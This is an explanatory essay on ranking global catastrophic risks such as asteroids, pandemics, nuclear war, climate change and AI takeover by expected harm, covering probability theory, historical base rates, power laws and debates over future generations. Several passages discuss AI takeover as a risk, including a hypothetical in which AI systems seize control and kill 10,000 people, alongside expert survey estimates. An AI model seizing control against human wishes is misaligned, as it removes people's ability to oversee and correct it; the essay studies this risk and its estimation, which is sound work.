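# Ranking global catastrophic risks when some have a historical record and others do not

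## What it means to rank risks by expected harm

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill people or ruin their lives across the whole planet. The standard examples are asteroid impacts, natural pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Over the past decade, many researchers have also turned to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. No government or charity can prepare for all of these equally, so people want to know which are the worst. In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring an official assessment of these five dangers and supervolcanoes. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the research organisation RAND.

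Global catastrophic risks are hard to rank because the evidence for them is so uneven. Astronomers can count asteroids and historians can count plagues, but no AI takeover has ever happened.

The usual common scale is expected harm. For each possible outcome, multiply its probability by the harm it would do, then add up the products:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome, h is its harm, and n is the number of outcomes. Mathematicians have calculated such sums since the 17th century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the word "risk" took on this technical meaning only with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American study of accidents at nuclear power plants. Analysts often measure harm in deaths, in which case expected harm is the number of deaths to expect on average.

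Two invented examples show how a rare danger can rank above a common one. Suppose flooding along a large river kills 5,000 people in 40% of years, 30,000 in 10%, and no one in the rest. The expected harm is 0.4 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 30,000, or 5,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a burst of radiation from space would kill 2 billion people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving in any given year. Its expected harm is 20,000 deaths a year, so it ranks above the floods, even though someone who lives to 80 can expect to see about forty floods and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the burst.

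Some people find that result perverse, and several philosophers have complained that technical definitions of risk leave out much that matters. The ranking is also hard to check in practice. If the burst's true probability is 1 in a million per year, its expected harm drops to 2,000 deaths a year and the floods rank first. (The two change places at 1 in 400,000.) A century of records would let us estimate the flood figures quite well, but it would do little to settle the burst's probability. The chance of a century without a burst is 99.9% at the higher probability and 99.99% at the lower. The ranking therefore depends on a number that ordinary observation can barely help us estimate, and it is fair to ask what such a number means.

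### Frequency, belief and Bayes' rule

One answer is that a probability is a frequency. If the river floods severely in a tenth of all years, the probability of a severe flood next year is one in ten. The mathematician Richard von Mises developed this idea most fully in the 1920s. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) explains that he applied probability only to a "collective", a long series of similar events in which the share showing some feature settles towards a fixed value.

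A reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar to the one being assessed. A base rate is how often an event has happened in that class, per year or per opportunity. Choosing the class takes judgement, and people strongly disagree about which class to use for a new technology.

Von Mises said it is meaningless to ask whether there is a probability that Germany will some day go to war with Liberia, because there is no long series of such cases. The same awkward conclusion would apply to AI takeover and to a nuclear war between two particular states.

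The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is on a scale from 0 to 1. Probabilities then make sense even for one-off events. A person's degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 75% sure that a thing will happen and 30% sure that it won't has made a mistake, because the two figures should add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how a bookmaker could exploit this mistake by selling that person two bets that together lose money whatever happens.

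Bayes' rule connects the two notions, since it gives the amount by which observed events should move a belief:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis h before taking evidence e into account. P(e | h) is the probability of seeing that evidence if h is true, and P(e) is the probability of seeing it whether or not h is true. The left-hand side is the new degree of belief in h.

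Psillos and Stergiou give an example of a factory with three machines. They make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. An item picked at random has a one-half chance of having come from the third machine, since that machine makes half the output. Overall, one item in thirty is faulty, so if the item turns out to be faulty, the probability rises to 0.04 × 0.5 ÷ (1/30), or 60%. Nobody would dispute the priors here, because they are frequencies taken from the production figures.

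Observations change the estimate far more for the invented flood than for the invented radiation burst. Take someone who is evenly split between two hypotheses about the river, that it floods in one year out of two or in one year out of ten. Ten years with five floods will raise their belief in the higher rate from 50% to above 99%, so the evidence outweighs the prior. Now take someone who is evenly split between an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for the radiation burst. A hundred years without a burst will lower their belief in the higher figure only from 50% to 49.98%, so their estimate still depends almost entirely on the prior.

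Bayesians disagree about how to choose a prior. Some accept any prior that is free of contradictions. Others also require it to assign equal probability to each possibility unless there is a reason to favour one. For most scientific questions, this disagreement matters less as data accumulate, but there is too little data on the largest risks for that to happen.

### Five risks and what their probabilities rest on

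Analysts estimate probabilities from counts of past events, physical theory, analogy with something better known, a chain of assumptions about how the event would come about, and expert judgement. A record-based estimate comes mainly from counting past events, and a model-based estimate comes mainly from assumptions about how the event would come about. Estimates for the five risks combine these sources in different proportions.

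| Risk | Main support for the probability | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Craters, telescope surveys, orbital physics | How many objects nobody has found yet |
| Natural pandemic | Counts of past outbreaks and their deaths | How far travel, crowded cities and modern medicine have changed the odds |
| Nuclear war | Past crises and near misses, chains of assumptions, expert judgement | What leaders would do under pressure |
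| Climate change | Measured warming, physical models | Tipping points, and the later decades generally |
| AI takeover | Analogy, chains of assumptions, expert judgement | Almost everything, including the route by which it would happen |

The quality of the estimates in the RAND assessment varies greatly between risks. For asteroids, Willis and colleagues gave average intervals between impacts of about 100 years for objects some 30 metres across, which could devastate a city; about 100,000 years for 300 metres; and about 10 million years for 3 kilometres, which would cause global devastation. For nuclear war, they reported published estimates of its probability in the 21st century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no figure for AI, citing little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling.

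Estimates of asteroid risk rest more on measurement than estimates of AI takeover do, with the other risks somewhere between, but the difference is one of degree because asteroid estimates also depend on models. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes the usual procedure. Astronomers estimate how often a single typical object would hit the Earth, partly by extrapolation, and then multiply by the estimated number of objects of each size. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, derived an impact frequency for objects of 140 metres and larger from a model of the asteroid population and NASA software that computes orbits. They found that such an impact somewhere on Earth is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. Although this frequency comes from a model, it is a good estimate because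 the physics is well understood and telescopes have found a great many asteroids.

The meaning of the result also depends on the object's size. Metre-sized rocks arrive more than once a year, so the calculation gives a frequency that anyone could check by counting arrivals. For large asteroids, the same formula gives a small annual probability, which no one will live long enough to check against a count.

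For every risk, the historical record contains fewer events as the harm grows. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* states that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply their probability. Plagues have killed enormous numbers of people, but none has ended humanity. Any estimate of the probability of extinction by pandemic therefore goes beyond the record, however many outbreaks went into the calculation.

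Climate change combines the two kinds of estimate more evenly than the other risks do. Thermometers have recorded the warming so far, and Willis and colleagues describe near-term temperature predictions as robust. Researchers have to use models to estimate what several more degrees would do to societies and ecosystems. Estimates of the risk of AI takeover rely least on the historical record, but they still have some factual basis, since analogies and surveys both start from something observed.

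Willis and colleagues declined to rank the six dangers by probability times consequence because of these differences. They argued that any probability for the novel or poorly understood dangers would deserve low confidence, whatever its source, and that making such numbers the main basis of comparison would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they described how each danger would unfold and how good the evidence was.

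A bare figure for AI takeover looks like a bare figure for asteroids, and a reader cannot tell from the digits which one to trust. But a government that divides a budget among these risks has in effect ranked them, whether or not it writes the numbers down, and the numbers don't have to be very exact. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that setting priorities may take no more than knowing which catastrophe is likelier. Ranking by expected harm also requires a rough idea of how deadly each catastrophe would be, since one may be a thousand times as deadly as another. Still, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten does not change the order if the next risk down is a hundred times smaller.

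The probability estimates used to calculate expected harm may be very imprecise. Rowe and Beard cite a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% for the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The top of that range is 7,000 times the bottom, and an expected harm calculated from it would have the same spread.

### How researchers have arrived at their numbers

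The fullest survey of such estimates comes from Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods, including some that nobody had yet applied to such hazards, into four families:

- **Analytical arguments** use no specific evidence about any hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which reasons from humanity's present place in its own history to how long that history is likely to last.
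- **Modelling** ranges from simple extrapolation of past events to fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into a disaster), networks of linked probabilities, and large scientific models that researchers have adapted to extreme cases.
- **Subjective opinion** covers one person's judgement and surveys that average many people's.
- **Structured methods** also start from opinion but try to improve it, for instance by giving more weight to people with good track records, by having experts exchange reasons and revise their answers, or by running betting markets.

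Of the 66 sources behind the claims, 45% relied at least in part on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Researchers had used extrapolation for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and had adapted large scientific models for asteroids, pandemics and climate change. For AI, they had mostly used simple surveys.

Beard and colleagues rated methods that use expert opinion as more rigorous than extrapolation from past events. On their four-point scale, extrapolation and simple models got a Low for rigour, surveys of experts got a Medium, and structured elicitation fell between Medium and High. Only adapted scientific models got a clear High. The ratings are informal, and they concern the extreme end of each risk, where extrapolation has to go furthest beyond the data. For ordinary floods, counting past events would surely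 do better.

Two sets of researchers estimated the risk that experiments on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and the safeguards against its spread then fail. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though the model was clear and its inputs came from historical data.

Beard and colleagues found no single best method. They mainly objected that poor estimates kept circulating when better ones were available, and that authors often hid their reasoning or doubts for fear of looking less credible. For AI, they recommended replacing loose surveys with structured elicitation. Researchers have since run larger surveys and more careful forecasting exercises on AI, but these also collect people's judgements.

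The review is also of limited use for ranking risks because it covers only probability, which is one of the two factors in expected harm, and its sources do not all estimate the probability of the same outcome. Some estimates are for human extinction, some are for the collapse of civilisation, and some are for events whose severity is not specified.

To rank risks by expected harm, analysts must first decide which harm counts, over what period, and against what background. They then estimate each risk, carefully counting past events where the record is rich and working out how much they can conclude from an absence of cases where it is empty. Climate change requires both measurements and models. For AI takeover, analysts look for historical analogues, break the event into a chain of steps and multiply the probabilities, or ask experts and combine their answers. Only then can they put the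 five risks in one order, and they must still decide whether a risk should rank lower because the evidence for it is weak.

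## Choosing the harm, the period and the baseline

"Nuclear war" could mean one bomb on one city, or thousands of warheads followed by worldwide famine. Calculating expected harm from the probability of nuclear war requires knowing how bad a war has to be to count.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute raised this problem in a reply to Beard and colleagues' review of methods. An existential catastrophe is an event whose harm passes some minimum, so its probability has two parts:

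P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm passes the minimum, if the event happens)

Suppose, using invented figures, that nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening this century and that one such war in ten would bring down civilisation. The probability of collapse through nuclear war is then 2%. Someone who agrees on the chance of war but thinks only one war in 500 would cause collapse gets 0.04%. To estimate the chance that a war would cause collapse, researchers have to study how survivors would cope, which is a different subject from missiles and crises.

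Beard and colleagues had set the minimum harm at the collapse of civilisation, but Baum pointed out that most of the studies in their review did not estimate the chance of exceeding it. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) called Baum's reply very valuable, but added that "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as descriptive. For example, whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts depends on what people value.

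Definitions of global catastrophe set very different minimums. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) lists some that begin at millions of deaths or tens of billions of dollars of damage. Others require a billion deaths, or the death of 10% or 25% of humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. These experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing such an outcome within five years, whereas AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 0.35% for AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The tournament's minimum, about 800 million deaths, is far higher than one million,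 but it can't explain the whole gap because the two groups answered three years apart.

### Four measures of harm

A ranking could use any of four measures:

- **Expected deaths per year** is the measure already used for the floods and the radiation burst.
- **The probability of a global catastrophe** is, here, the chance that a disaster kills over 10% of humanity within five years.
- **The probability of extinction** is the chance that humanity ends. Some forecasting studies count any fall below 5,000 people.
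- **Loss including future generations** adds the lives that extinction or permanent ruin would prevent.

Four invented catastrophes, in a world of 8 billion people, come out very differently on them.

| Catastrophe | Deaths | Over 10% dead within five years? | Extinction? | Loss to future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and crop failure kill 20 million people a year for 80 years | 1.6 billion | No | No | Modest, if societies recover |
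| A nuclear war and famine kill 1 billion people in two years | 1 billion | Yes | No | Modest, if societies recover |
| A pandemic leaves 3,000 survivors | Almost 8 billion | Yes | Yes, on the 5,000 rule | Probably vast |
| AI systems seize control and kill 10,000 people | 10,000 | No | No | Possibly as large as from extinction |

The climate disaster kills 600 million more people than the war, but it is not a global catastrophe on the 10% test because it kills 100 million people, or 1.25% of the population, in any five years. It would have to be eight times as deadly to meet the test. The five-year period matters for real events too. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether any recorded event would qualify.

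A short window makes a forecast easier to check afterwards, which is useful in a tournament but does not justify leaving slow deaths out of a budget. Baum cites a definition by Kemp and colleagues that allows the harm to unfold over "years or decades" but requires the loss of 25% of humanity and severe disruption of critical systems such as food. A cut-off date can also exclude slow harm. Many climate studies stop at 2100, but Baum notes that warming will probably be worse after that if greenhouse gases keep accumulating.

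Expected deaths per year is a good measure of a slow disaster, but it gives almost no weight to a takeover that kills few people. Some researchers have tried to put loss of control on the same scale as other harms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels of severity, with matching entries for deaths, money and social damage, and its top level includes "near-total value capture by AI". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both. These scales are useful, but each includes a judgement about how many deaths a lasting loss of control is equivalent to, and there is no agreed figure.

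### Converting between periods

One estimate may be for a year and another for a century. If a risk has the same probability p every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − p)^t. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^t

A danger with an annual probability of 1% has a 9.6% chance of happening within ten years and a 63% chance within a hundred. Multiplying 1% by 100 would wrongly give certainty. Multiplication is accurate enough for very small risks. For example, an asteroid impact that happens once in 10 million years has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a century.

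A cumulative risk P over t years converts to an annual risk of p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t). The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over about a century at one in six, which is equivalent to 0.18% a year.

The formula assumes a steady rate, which suits some risks much better than others. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the 2022 tournament's forecasts for several dates. The superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, put the chance of a nuclear global catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030. At a steady rate, that would grow to just under 5% by 2100, close to the 4% they actually gave. For AI they gave 0.01% by 2030, which would grow to only 0.1% by 2100, but their actual figure was 2.13%, more than twenty times as high. They evidently expected the danger from AI to rise, so any "annual risk of AI takeover"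 has to be given for a specific year.

Changing the period and the harm together can shrink a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. When the question was about severe harm, including major population decline or very low well-being, over the next thousand years, the median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

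### What people are doing about it

Every estimate also assumes something about what people will do. The usual baselines are current policy, no mitigation, and the best realistic response.

For an asteroid, "no mitigation" has a clear meaning: nobody deflects it. Its orbit is the same whichever government is in power, so an analyst can calculate the chance of impact first and the effect of a deflection mission afterwards. Emissions are nearly as clear. A modeller can specify so many tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and work out the warming, and people who disagree about which path the world will take can still agree on what each path means. (How many people the warming would kill is harder to pin down, because that also depends on how well societies adapt.)

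AI has no such quantity to hold fixed. Developers do safety work while they build the systems, governments keep changing the rules, and it is hard to say what "current policy" will amount to once the systems have changed. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge the same 24 risks under two baselines. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. When they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigation, the number fell to five. Their estimate for competitive racing between developers or states fell from 16.6% to 7%, while their estimate for concentration of power fell only from 18% to 11%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

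The tournament's AI forecasts have a hidden baseline of the same kind. Hadshar lists successful regulation among the arguments for a low risk and failed regulation among the arguments for a high one, so each forecaster's number includes a guess about policy. Comparing this number with the chance that an undeflected asteroid hits the Earth can make the asteroid risk look too high relative to the AI risk, because only the AI figure has been lowered to account for human efforts to prevent harm.

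The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone with a little extra money to spend needs to know the risk that remains under current policy, while someone designing a budget from scratch needs to know the risk without mitigation. The choice may change priorities. Hadshar reports that when tournament participants divided an additional $10,000 among the risks, AI got the largest share. In the final survey they also divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything, and the superforecasters put nuclear risk first.

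### One catastrophe with several causes

Suppose there is a 3% chance of a global catastrophe through nuclear war this century and a 2% chance of one through AI takeover, and that in half of the takeover cases the AI systems cause the catastrophe by starting a nuclear war. The chance that at least one happens is 4%, rather than the 5% you get by adding the two, because the 1% chance of a takeover through nuclear war is included in both figures.

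Both figures can still be correct. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove 3 percentage points of risk (if the AI systems found no other weapon), and preventing AI takeover would remove 2. The shared cases belong under both headings when the analyst is deciding which cause to tackle. Calculating the total risk requires counting each shared case only once, so the analyst needs a rule for placing it, such as assigning it to the earliest cause without which the disaster would not have happened.

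The risk categories in published estimates overlap. Participants in the tournament named nuclear and biological weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their 24 headings, and they warn readers not to use the separate figures to calculate the probability of at least one catastrophe.

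Overlap between causes of extinction should make their separate probabilities add up to more than the probability of extinction from any cause, but in the tournament they added up to less. The superforecasters' figures for extinction by 2100 from biological, nuclear, AI and natural non-biological causes add up to about 0.47%, while their figure for extinction from any cause, asked as a separate question, was 1%. The list of causes was incomplete, and medians from separate questions need not add up even with a complete list. Subtracting the listed causes from the total is therefore a bad way to estimate the risk from unlisted ones.

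Causes can also combine. Baum points out that several catastrophes, none of them bad enough alone, may together pass the minimum. Ord deals with this by separating direct risks from "risk factors", which make other disasters more likely. Climate change could be a risk factor if drought helped to start a nuclear war. An analyst who counted all the deaths from that war under "nuclear" would understate the risk from climate change. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) reasonably doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors cleanly.

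### Counting future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The death tolls are almost the same, but Parfit held that extinction would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lifespans of a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth a hundred million lives. Jason Matheny also gave 10¹⁶ as a low estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth. In a ranking that used this figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count for 10 billion lives, and would rank above a war that was certain to kill a billion people and leave the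 rest to rebuild.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. On this view, an AI takeover with few deaths could rank beside extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves also finds extinction alone inadequate as a definition.

Cremer and Kemp object that such definitions do not specify how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two analysts can apply them to the same event and disagree. They would rather study extinction risk separately from the ethics of the far future. Baum objects that Ord's wording, taken literally, excludes any event that leaves even a tiny chance of recovery. Ord doubts that any realistic heat stress could cause an existential catastrophe, because people could survive in some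 coastal and high places even after 20°C of warming. Baum replies that so much heat could still plausibly cause civilisation to collapse.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes the arithmetic. In Bostrom's scenario, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of doing so requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many of the people who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. If the risk per century is a constant r, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 99 at a risk of 1% and four at 20%.

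At 10 billion lives per century, four centuries would contain 40 billion. Extinction would then be about six times as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today, compared with more than a million times as bad on Bostrom's figure. Thorstad adds that populations may shrink. One demographic projection, which assumes that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, implies that no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born.

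In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if the risk per century stays constant and each century is worth the same, removing every extinction risk for this century is worth one extra century of human life, however high the risk was. This is because humanity would still face the same risk in the next century. The conclusion would not follow if humanity were passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to almost nothing and stays there, but Thorstad thinks the evidence for that is weak.

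The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, answers that lasting safety doesn't have to be likely. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would then survive the present danger and reach it, the expected value of the future falls by a factor of only a hundred, from Bostrom's 10^16 lives to 10^14. The arithmetic is right, because an average over possible futures depends mostly on the largest. But a commenter on the essay noted that the case for preventing extinction now rests on a further assumption, that some technology could remove nearly all other risks.

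Discounting also shrinks the future. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a life today, and an endless, steady stream of births counts for no more than about a century of undiscounted births. But at that rate, someone in 1526 should have cared more about one death that year than about a hundred deaths now, which many philosophers find indefensible. Some don't discount but see no moral value in creating additional happy people, so they consider extinction terrible mainly for those who die in it.

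Tiny probabilities of vast losses can dominate the whole calculation. Philosophers call accepting this result "fanaticism". Bentham's Bulldog accepts it, arguing that if there is a 0.01% chance of a future with 10^52 happy people, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^28 lives. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on guesses about extinction, where evidence is scarcest, and millions of expected deaths from pandemics or war would make no visible difference to it.

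One way to avoid huge expected values is to say that larger possible futures are less likely, by enough to keep the expected values modest. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the size of the future grows, and that any real doubt about this makes the expected values huge again. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Baum notes that policymakers often do this, and thinks it may be reasonable to set aside risks that are many orders of magnitude less likely than the main ones. But which risks fall below the cut-off depends on the period. With a cut-off of one in a million, an analyst would ignore an asteroid that strikes once in 10 million years when looking at a single year, but not when looking at a century.

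## Estimating a risk from past events

Once an analyst has settled on the harm, the period and the baseline, they can estimate a risk from history by defining the event, choosing which years to search, counting the recorded cases and allowing for unrecorded ones. Dividing the count by the number of years gives a rate. The analyst may then have to extend that rate to events larger than almost any in the record, and adjust it for changes in the world since those events.

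The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied most of these steps to disasters of every kind in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each toll by the world population when the event began. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity in under ten years. The full list, in the draft *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, runs from the Qin wars of unification in China, which began in 230 BC, to the Second World War. Eleven of the 17 began after 1500, a rate of about two a century.

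Each of those choices affects the result. The ten-year limit excludes slow disasters such as the Mongol conquests. Measuring deaths as a share of humanity ranks the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China (13 million dead, 4.6%) above the Second World War (70 million, 3.1%). Steinhardt admits that many of the older tolls are partly guesswork.

The starting year matters even more. Only six of the 17 events fall in the 1,700 years before 1500, so the earlier rate is about a sixth of the later one. Steinhardt attributes this largely to reporting bias: recent disasters are more likely to have left a record. The apparent rate rises even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Chinese epidemic records show the same pattern. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* found 5,338 entries over about 2,500 years, only 247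 of them from before the Ming dynasty took power in 1368, and warns that better record-keeping may explain part of the later increase.

Starting in 1500 avoids the worst gaps in the record but leaves fewer events to count. The rate is 0.018 a year for 1500 to 1899, 0.032 since 1900, and zero since 1945.

Some analysts try to correct old death tolls instead. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an online analysis of epidemic deaths, assumes that the surviving figures include 10% of the true deaths in 1700, 22.5% in 1800 and 90% in 1900, so it multiplies a toll from 1700 by ten. The percentages come from the same analyst's work on war deaths and are supported mainly by their agreement with an expert's guesses. The correction also can't account for epidemics that left no record. Small epidemics are the most likely to be missing, which makes large ones look like a bigger share of the total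 than they were.

### From a rate to a probability

The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is to treat catastrophes as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate. At λ events a year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. For small rates, this gives almost the same answer as the earlier formula for cumulative risk. At a rate of 0.02 a year, there is a 77% chance that the 74 years to 2100 will include another event that kills 1% of humanity.

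The Poisson model also shows how much chance could have affected the count. With 11 observed events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period is 5.5 to 19.7, or about 0.01 to 0.04 events a year. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the death tolls are correct and the events are independent. Not all of them were independent. The Spanish flu spread during the last year of the First World War, and two of the Indian famines on the list began six years apart. Steinhardt notes that famine often weakened people before an epidemic reached them.

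No event on the list has begun since 1939, but that doesn't prove the rate has fallen. At a steady 0.02 a year, a gap of 87 years has about an 18% chance of occurring. Smaller disasters provide more data. Counting everything that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, Steinhardt found nine famines in the first half of the 20th century and one in the second. If the rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a 1% chance of a split at least that uneven, with fewer famines in the second half. Major wars fell from five to one, and a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Epidemics fell only from two to one.

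There is fairly good evidence that famines have become rarer, but only weak evidence that wars have. Whether these declines continue will depend on their causes. Steinhardt credits the fall in famines to better food production and storage, which will probably last, and the fall in wars to American dominance, which may not.

### Extending the rate to larger events

The deadliest event since 1500 on Steinhardt's list is the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity. Only the Black Death (27%) and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian (15%) killed more than 10%, and both fall outside the period Steinhardt used to estimate the rate. To estimate how often such events happen, Steinhardt fitted a rule to the smaller ones, in which an event's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity it kills. An event ten times as deadly is then about a tenth as common, so an event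 that kills 10% of humanity has a rate of about 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years.

Counting events directly gives a similar answer. Two plagues in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.001 a year, with a 95% range from roughly 0.0001 to 0.004. But the plagues took seven and eight years, so they may not meet the stricter test of killing 10% within five years.

Steinhardt's rule is an example of a power law:

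rate(at least s) = rate(at least s₀) × (s₀ / s)^α

Here s₀ is a size for which there are enough events to count, s is the larger size of interest, and α is the exponent. The smaller the exponent, the more slowly the rate falls as events get bigger. Power laws allow far more extreme values than the bell curve that describes human height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million of them would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (Clauset, 2019, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*).

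Steinhardt's exponent is 1. Keeping the same count of 0.02 a year for 1% events and changing only the exponent gives very different forecasts.

| Exponent | Average gap between 10% events | Chance of a 10% event in 74 years | Chance of a 50% event in 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 years | 37% | 19% |
| 1 | 500 years | 14% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1,580 years | 5% | 0.4% |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of eight for a 10% event and by a factor of about 45 for a 50% event. The error grows with distance from the data, so it is largest for the worst outcomes.

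The exponent also determines which disasters contribute most to expected harm. At an exponent of 1, disasters that kill 10% to 100% of humanity are a tenth as common as those that kill 1% to 10%, but ten times as deadly, so the two groups contribute equally to expected deaths. Below 1, the largest disasters account for most of the total. A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, but a disaster cannot kill more people than exist, so the distribution must be capped. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, the same count of past events gives about 30 million expected deaths a year at an exponent of 0.5, 9 million at 1 and 4.5 million at 1.5.

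The rule also cannot hold for the largest events. With an exponent of 1, an event that killed everybody would happen once every 5,000 years on average, and humanity is far older than that. Above some size, events must be rarer than the rule predicts, but there have been too few very large events to show where this begins.

Steinhardt's rule also fails for smaller events. At 0.1% of humanity, it predicts 0.2 events a year, but the recorded rate is 0.08. The missing events may have gone unrecorded, or event sizes may follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. A broad log-normal distribution looks much like a power law whose exponent slowly increases with size, so the exponent of a power law fitted to such data depends on where the fit begins.

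Steinhardt's rates also combine wars, famines and epidemics. Ranking separate risks requires a record for each, and the records for asteroids, pandemics and wars differ a good deal in quality.

### Asteroids

Geologists have confirmed about 200 impact craters on Earth. Erosion has destroyed many others, and some were lost when old sea floor sank into the planet's interior. An object that falls into deep ocean may leave no crater. The Moon has no weather or oceans, so its craters last much longer, and researchers use them to estimate how many impacts are missing from Earth's record.

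Recorded history contains too few impacts to show precisely how often they happen. In 1908 an object tens of metres across exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. One such event in 118 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average interval of anywhere from 21 to more than 4,000 years.

Astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting asteroids instead of past impacts. Roughly 1,000 asteroids at least a kilometre across pass near the Earth's orbit, and each has about a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. Together they would hit about once in 500,000 years. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a survey that has found 900 of these asteroids has an error of about 30, or 3%. Their sizes are less certain, because astronomers usually estimate them from brightness, and a large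 dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one.

Asteroid impacts also roughly follow a power law. The energy of an impact rises with the cube of the asteroid's diameter. Measured by energy, the intervals between impacts in the RAND assessment give an exponent of about 1 for diameters between 30 and 300 metres, and about two-thirds between 300 metres and 3 kilometres. That is a heavy tail, but it is much less troubling than the same exponent for wars or plagues, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to see and astronomers can count them before any hit Earth.

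Cataloguing asteroids also changes the probability of an impact. An average of one impact every 500,000 years gives a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Suppose astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and calculated from their orbits that none of them will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% could still hit, so the chance drops to 1 in 100,000. The asteroids are on the same paths as before, but the astronomers have replaced an average over all possible orbits with the actual orbits. If one of those orbits had led to the Earth, the probability would have risen towards certainty.

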